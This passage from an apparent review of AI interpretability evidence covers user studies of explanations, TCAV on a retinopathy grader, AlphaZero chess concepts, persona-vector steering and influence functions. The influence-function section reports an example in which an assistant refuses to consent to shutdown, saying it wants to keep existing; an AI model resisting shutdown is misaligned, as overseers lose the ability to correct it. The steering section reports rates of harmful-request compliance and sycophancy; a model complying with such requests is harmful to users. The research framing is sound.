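People did worse than the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing, so the concepts misled them. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture. But colour and shape occupy the same part of the animal, so highlighting that part can't show which of them matters. The researchers had predicted this problem before collecting the data. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output, at between 0.21 and 0.34.

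Counterfactuals were better than the sorted pictures at revealing colour, but the overall difference was not significant. The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, and some people concluded that the network used the background.

These results have little bearing on TCAV, where the analyst chooses and names the concept. The label "red" on a TCAV score would have distinguished colour from shape, provided that the CAV itself did. The participants also had a list of five attributes to judge, so the study doesn't show whether they would have thought of colour themselves.

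Other evidence on discovered concepts is more positive. *CRAFT* (2022), which also factorizes activations, reports that its concepts helped people significantly in two of the three scenarios tested. *VisionLogic* (2025) applies Colin and colleagues' procedure to its own concepts and to those from CRAFT and ACE, with up to 15 training pictures per session. In both studies, the developers tested their own method. CRAFT users may also have had an easier task than telling apart two features that cover the same area.

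### Why the studies don't produce a ranking

People benefited most when they could recognise the evidence they were shown. Heatmaps helped with a snowy background but not with fox ears, and nearest images helped with birds but not with dog breeds in the full mix of pictures. People also did well with predictions alone. In Sixt and colleagues' study, neither explanation was significantly better overall than pictures sorted by the model's predictions, which require no explanation method.

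Automatic scores predicted these outcomes poorly. Besides the deletion test, Nguyen and colleagues checked three common measures of whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object. None of the three had a correlation above 0.22 with people's accuracy.

The studies can't be used to rank the three kinds of explanation because they gave people different tasks and tested different versions of each method. A heatmap that helps someone predict a network's output may not help them decide whether to deploy it. Results for nearest images can't be assumed to apply to influence rankings, nor can results for discovered concepts be assumed to apply to TCAV. A good result for a few TCAV scores might not hold for a long list, since people struggle with explanations that contain many concepts.

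Adebayo and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because they tested all three kinds of explanation on the same task and varied whether people received a warning. A clearer test would ask people to name the shortcut. It would need about 80 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent in the share who succeed. Testing three explanations and a control group, each with and without a warning, would take about 650 people, more than three times as many as Adebayo and colleagues recruited.

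## Applications to real models, where the true answer is unknown

For a model built for ordinary use, unlike one with a planted shortcut, nobody knows what a correct explanation should show. Researchers have instead checked explanations against experts' opinions and the model's mistakes, and by changing the model's activations or training data.

### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced) for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight. Doctors grade by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. The researchers used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with one medical expert.

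For level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign that they don't. For level 1, a type of aneurysm (HMA) had a fairly high score, although it is more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 photographs as level 2, which Kim and colleagues consider consistent with the HMA score. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance at level 1.

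The network's mistakes are useful evidence because they don't depend on TCAV, but they fit the concept score less well than they seem to. If a move towards HMA raises the class score for level 1, it makes the correct grade more likely. HMA could cause the mistake only if the same move raised the level 2 score more, for instance by 0.5 compared with 0.2, and the TCAV score for level 1 doesn't measure that. Editing HMA out of level 1 photographs and having the network grade them again would test this directly.

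The agreement at level 4 is also fairly weak evidence, because a network can grade accurately without relying on what doctors know about the disease. Nicolson and colleagues also found scores that a dermatologist would expect in their melanoma network, but concluded that its CAVs for medical concepts could not give meaningful scores.

Kim and colleagues also reported possible biases in two widely used image classifiers. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept representing one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". Other researchers had already noticed the ping-pong link using a different method, which makes it more credible than a result that only matches intuition. The apron result depends on the t-test that Pfau and colleagues found too lenient for that class.

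### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses these outputs to choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network without the search to find out whether it had learned concepts that human players use.

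A short program can compute many chess concepts exactly, so the researchers didn't need example pictures. One such program returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 116 concepts of their own and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept, they trained a linear model on up to 100,000 positions to predict the concept's value from the activations, and repeated this for every layer and many points in the network's training.

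For many concepts, predictions were poor until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly across the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. Predictions from the raw position or from an untrained network's activations were much worse, so training had made the concepts easier to read from the activations.

McGrath and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how a concept relates to the network's outputs. To study that, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's estimate of the result, $v$, from the concepts alone:

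$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_N c_N + b)$$

Each $c$ is the value of a concept in a position, and each $w$ is a fitted weight. When the only concepts were differences in piece counts, the weights approached the values players normally give the pieces, such as several pawns for a rook. In a version with broader concepts, Stockfish's "imbalance" score had a weight close to zero. The researchers could predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. The network therefore seems to encode imbalance in its early layers but not use it directly to judge a position.

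The formula is only a partial check, because it relies on correlations across positions. If players with more mobile pieces also tend to have safer kings, mobility's apparent effect can come from king safety. An analyst could instead remove a piece and see how the network's estimate changes, although this changes several concepts at once.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, provided a better check. He compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results, so the scores could not have influenced him as they might an expert who had already seen them. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games against the version at 16,000, had a much better grasp of material (the value of the pieces). In later versions he saw improvements mainly in king safety. The fitted weights followed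 a similar order, with material first and king safety later.

#### Teaching a concept to someone else

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that nobody had named. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a direction in activation space along which the preferred sequence scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step.

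To check whether such a direction meant anything, the researchers used it to pick example positions and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in them. This student improved more on new positions for the same concept than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, a control they needed because any lesson from a stronger player might help. They discarded 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts at this stage, so the result applies only to the small group they kept.

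Schut and colleagues also tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first, and 24 of 51 new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions. None of them studied random positions for comparison, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But players improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

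### Persona vectors

In a language model, researchers can push the activations along a direction and read what the model writes. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Steering adds a multiple of the vector to a layer's activations:

$$a' = a + c\,v$$

A positive $c$ should strengthen the trait and a negative $c$ should weaken it. Steering is a stronger test of whether the direction affects behaviour than concept sensitivity is, because it takes a large step along the direction and changes the generated text.

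In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for these two traits on three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without steering, the models showed the traits at rates of 4 to 34 percent. Subtracting a trait's vector while a model wrote brought the rate below 6 percent in every case. The text stayed coherent except when the researchers subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1-8B, which reduced coherence to 40 percent at the strongest setting.

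These results support naming each vector after its trait, but a vector can also affect other behaviour. Tang and colleagues looked for side effects in preventative steering, which adds the vector while a model trains on examples of the trait. The weights then need to change less to produce the trait, and the engineer removes the vector after training. The table shows the results for the hallucination vector. An attack is a harmful request from a standard test set, and it succeeds if the model complies.

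| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The "hallucination" vector changed the models' refusal of harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. Training on the hallucination examples had already made the models more likely to comply, and part of the effect may come from the steering counteracting that. The improvement was smaller on another set of unsafe requests. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and didn't test random vectors, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to this vector.

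*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares each steering vector with ten random vectors of the same strength as a control, measuring how much each one changes a model's preference for agreeing with the user. It reports that ready-made vectors for playing certain roles rival a vector built specifically for sycophancy at reducing it. If several directions can reduce the same behaviour, successful steering doesn't identify one of them as the model's own representation of that behaviour. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may rarely use that direction without steering.

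Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to find training examples that would give a model a trait. Kowal and colleagues' filtering and retraining tests support using the vectors this way for large groups of examples.

### Tracing a reply to its training text

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to study which training texts influenced a language model's replies. In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing. They ranked training passages by their influence on this reply for two models, with 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

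For the smaller model, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America, and another said that a government had no right to "continue existing". For the larger model, the top passages shared few words with the conversation but had a related theme. The first was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The second was about a man close to death in a desert, and the third about living with a chronic illness. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift towards more abstract connections in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

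The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either list, because some of the method's errors should affect both in the same way. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in much smaller controlled experiments, where influence rankings for reflexive pronouns included more related sentence structures as the models and training sets grew. But the approximation could also get better or worse with model size, and nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the passages about Hal.

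That retraining might not have been informative anyway, because the influence was spread over many passages and removing the top few would probably have changed little. The search also covered only a fraction of the pretraining text, the large body of general text that a model learns from first. It left out fine-tuning, although a fine-tuned model had written the reply.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning. This is plausible, but the lists of top passages are weak evidence against planning. They expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together). If training had produced a circuit for planning, the lists could look the same.

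The finding about word order is easier to check. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. For the prompt "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital, Warsaw" should have an influence, while "Warsaw is Poland's capital" should have almost none. A researcher can test this by training a model on invented facts written in one order and asking about them in the other.

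### Does an influential passage have to state the fact?

It is easier to judge whether a passage is relevant when the question is factual. Ruis and colleagues compared factual and reasoning questions in 2025, using EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. This is still far better than chance, because if the search covered 5 million documents, a random ranking would put any given document in the top 500 once in 10,000 tries. But someone looking for the source of an answer would often find no document in the list that supported it.

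For reasoning questions, there may be no such document. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites tracing work in which answers to knowledge questions looked more like memorization and answers to reasoning questions more like generalization.

Researchers disagree about what it means that the keyword search BM25 beat TrackStar at finding fact-stating passages in Chang and colleagues' tests.

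One interpretation is that influence methods work badly on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that they performed poorly on several tasks and in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. An earlier experiment, described by Sindlinger and colleagues, also supports this interpretation. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it hadn't known, so the supporting examples should have been important, but BM25 still did better than TracIn at finding them.

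The other interpretation is that a passage can influence an answer without stating it. Matlin and colleagues interpret Chang and colleagues' result this way, and suggest that the influential passages taught the model which names and relations tend to go together. A model trained on text where "Warsaw" often appears near Polish surnames and street names could choose "Poland" from a list of countries even if the text never said that Warsaw is its capital. Studies that Sindlinger and colleagues review make this plausible. In one, models recalled some facts even though no sentence in the training text mentioned both names. Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiment provides further evidence. Models retrained without the sentences that supported a set of facts still recalled most of the facts in that set that they had recalled before.

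The greater effect of TrackStar's passages on the model's predictions fits this reading. But Chang and colleagues measured that effect by training the finished model for one more step on each passage. This shows what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during its original training. Matlin and colleagues similarly note that text that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it.

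A clearer test would be to retrain the model without the 500 passages that each method ranks highest, and compare how much the probability of the correct answer falls. If influence methods fail, removing BM25's passages should lower the probability at least as much as removing theirs, but if the passages that most influence the answer aren't the ones that state the fact, removing the influence methods' passages should lower it more. The test would have to cover many facts, because a common fact may appear in thousands of passages, and the model could still learn it after either removal.

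Current evidence suggests that both interpretations are partly right. A low share of fact-stating passages doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, because models clearly learn some facts indirectly. But indirect learning doesn't explain every strange passage. Sindlinger and colleagues traced many of the verbless fragments in their rankings to how they scaled the gradients, which is a fault of the method. Indirect learning also can't easily explain the results of the experiments with newly taught facts, because the model had little else to learn those facts from.

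### Using a ranking to change a model

According to Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2025 to find the documents that made a 160-million-parameter language model produce toxic text, then removed documents from its training data. Removing the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

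The document scores had mixed common function words, a few unusual tokens in harmless text, and passages that were actually toxic. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic prompts and penalised only about 2 percent of the tokens during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level in models with up to a billion parameters. This is better evidence than a list of plausible documents, because it is a measured change in the trained model. It doesn't show that the method chose the tokens for the right reason, or that a simple classifier for toxic words would have done worse with the same amount of computation.

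Matlin and colleagues propose that developers use attribution to choose pretraining data, but they say the proposal still needs such comparisons. Anthropic took part in the influence study of the 52-billion-parameter model, and DepMind took part in both AlphaZero studies. However, all the applications described here are research, and none of the papers describes a company or regulator that approved, delayed or withdrew a model because of a concept score or a training-point ranking. Rankings are also harder for outside auditors to produce, because developers of many leading models don't publish the training data.

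### Convincing cases and error rates

A convincing case can give researchers a hypothesis they would not otherwise have tested. The doctor's concern about HMA, the idea that AlphaZero stops using imbalance, and the effect of word order suggest specific experiments. A case can also show that a method sometimes finds something real, as when the student network learned from AlphaZero's concepts.

An explanation's plausibility is only weak evidence that it is correct if wrong explanations often look plausible too. Suppose half of a method's explanations are correct, and experts find 90 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones plausible. An explanation they find plausible then has a 60 percent chance of being correct, up from 50 percent. Their approval would be stronger evidence if wrong explanations usually looked implausible, but nobody has measured how often wrong explanations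 look plausible in these applications.

Selected examples don't show how often explanations are wrong. If researchers examine 40 replies and publish the five clearest lists of influential passages, readers learn nothing about the other 35. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose the cases before seeing the explanations, then check each explanation independently, such as by retraining the model or editing the input. Even if 20 out of 20 explanations were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.
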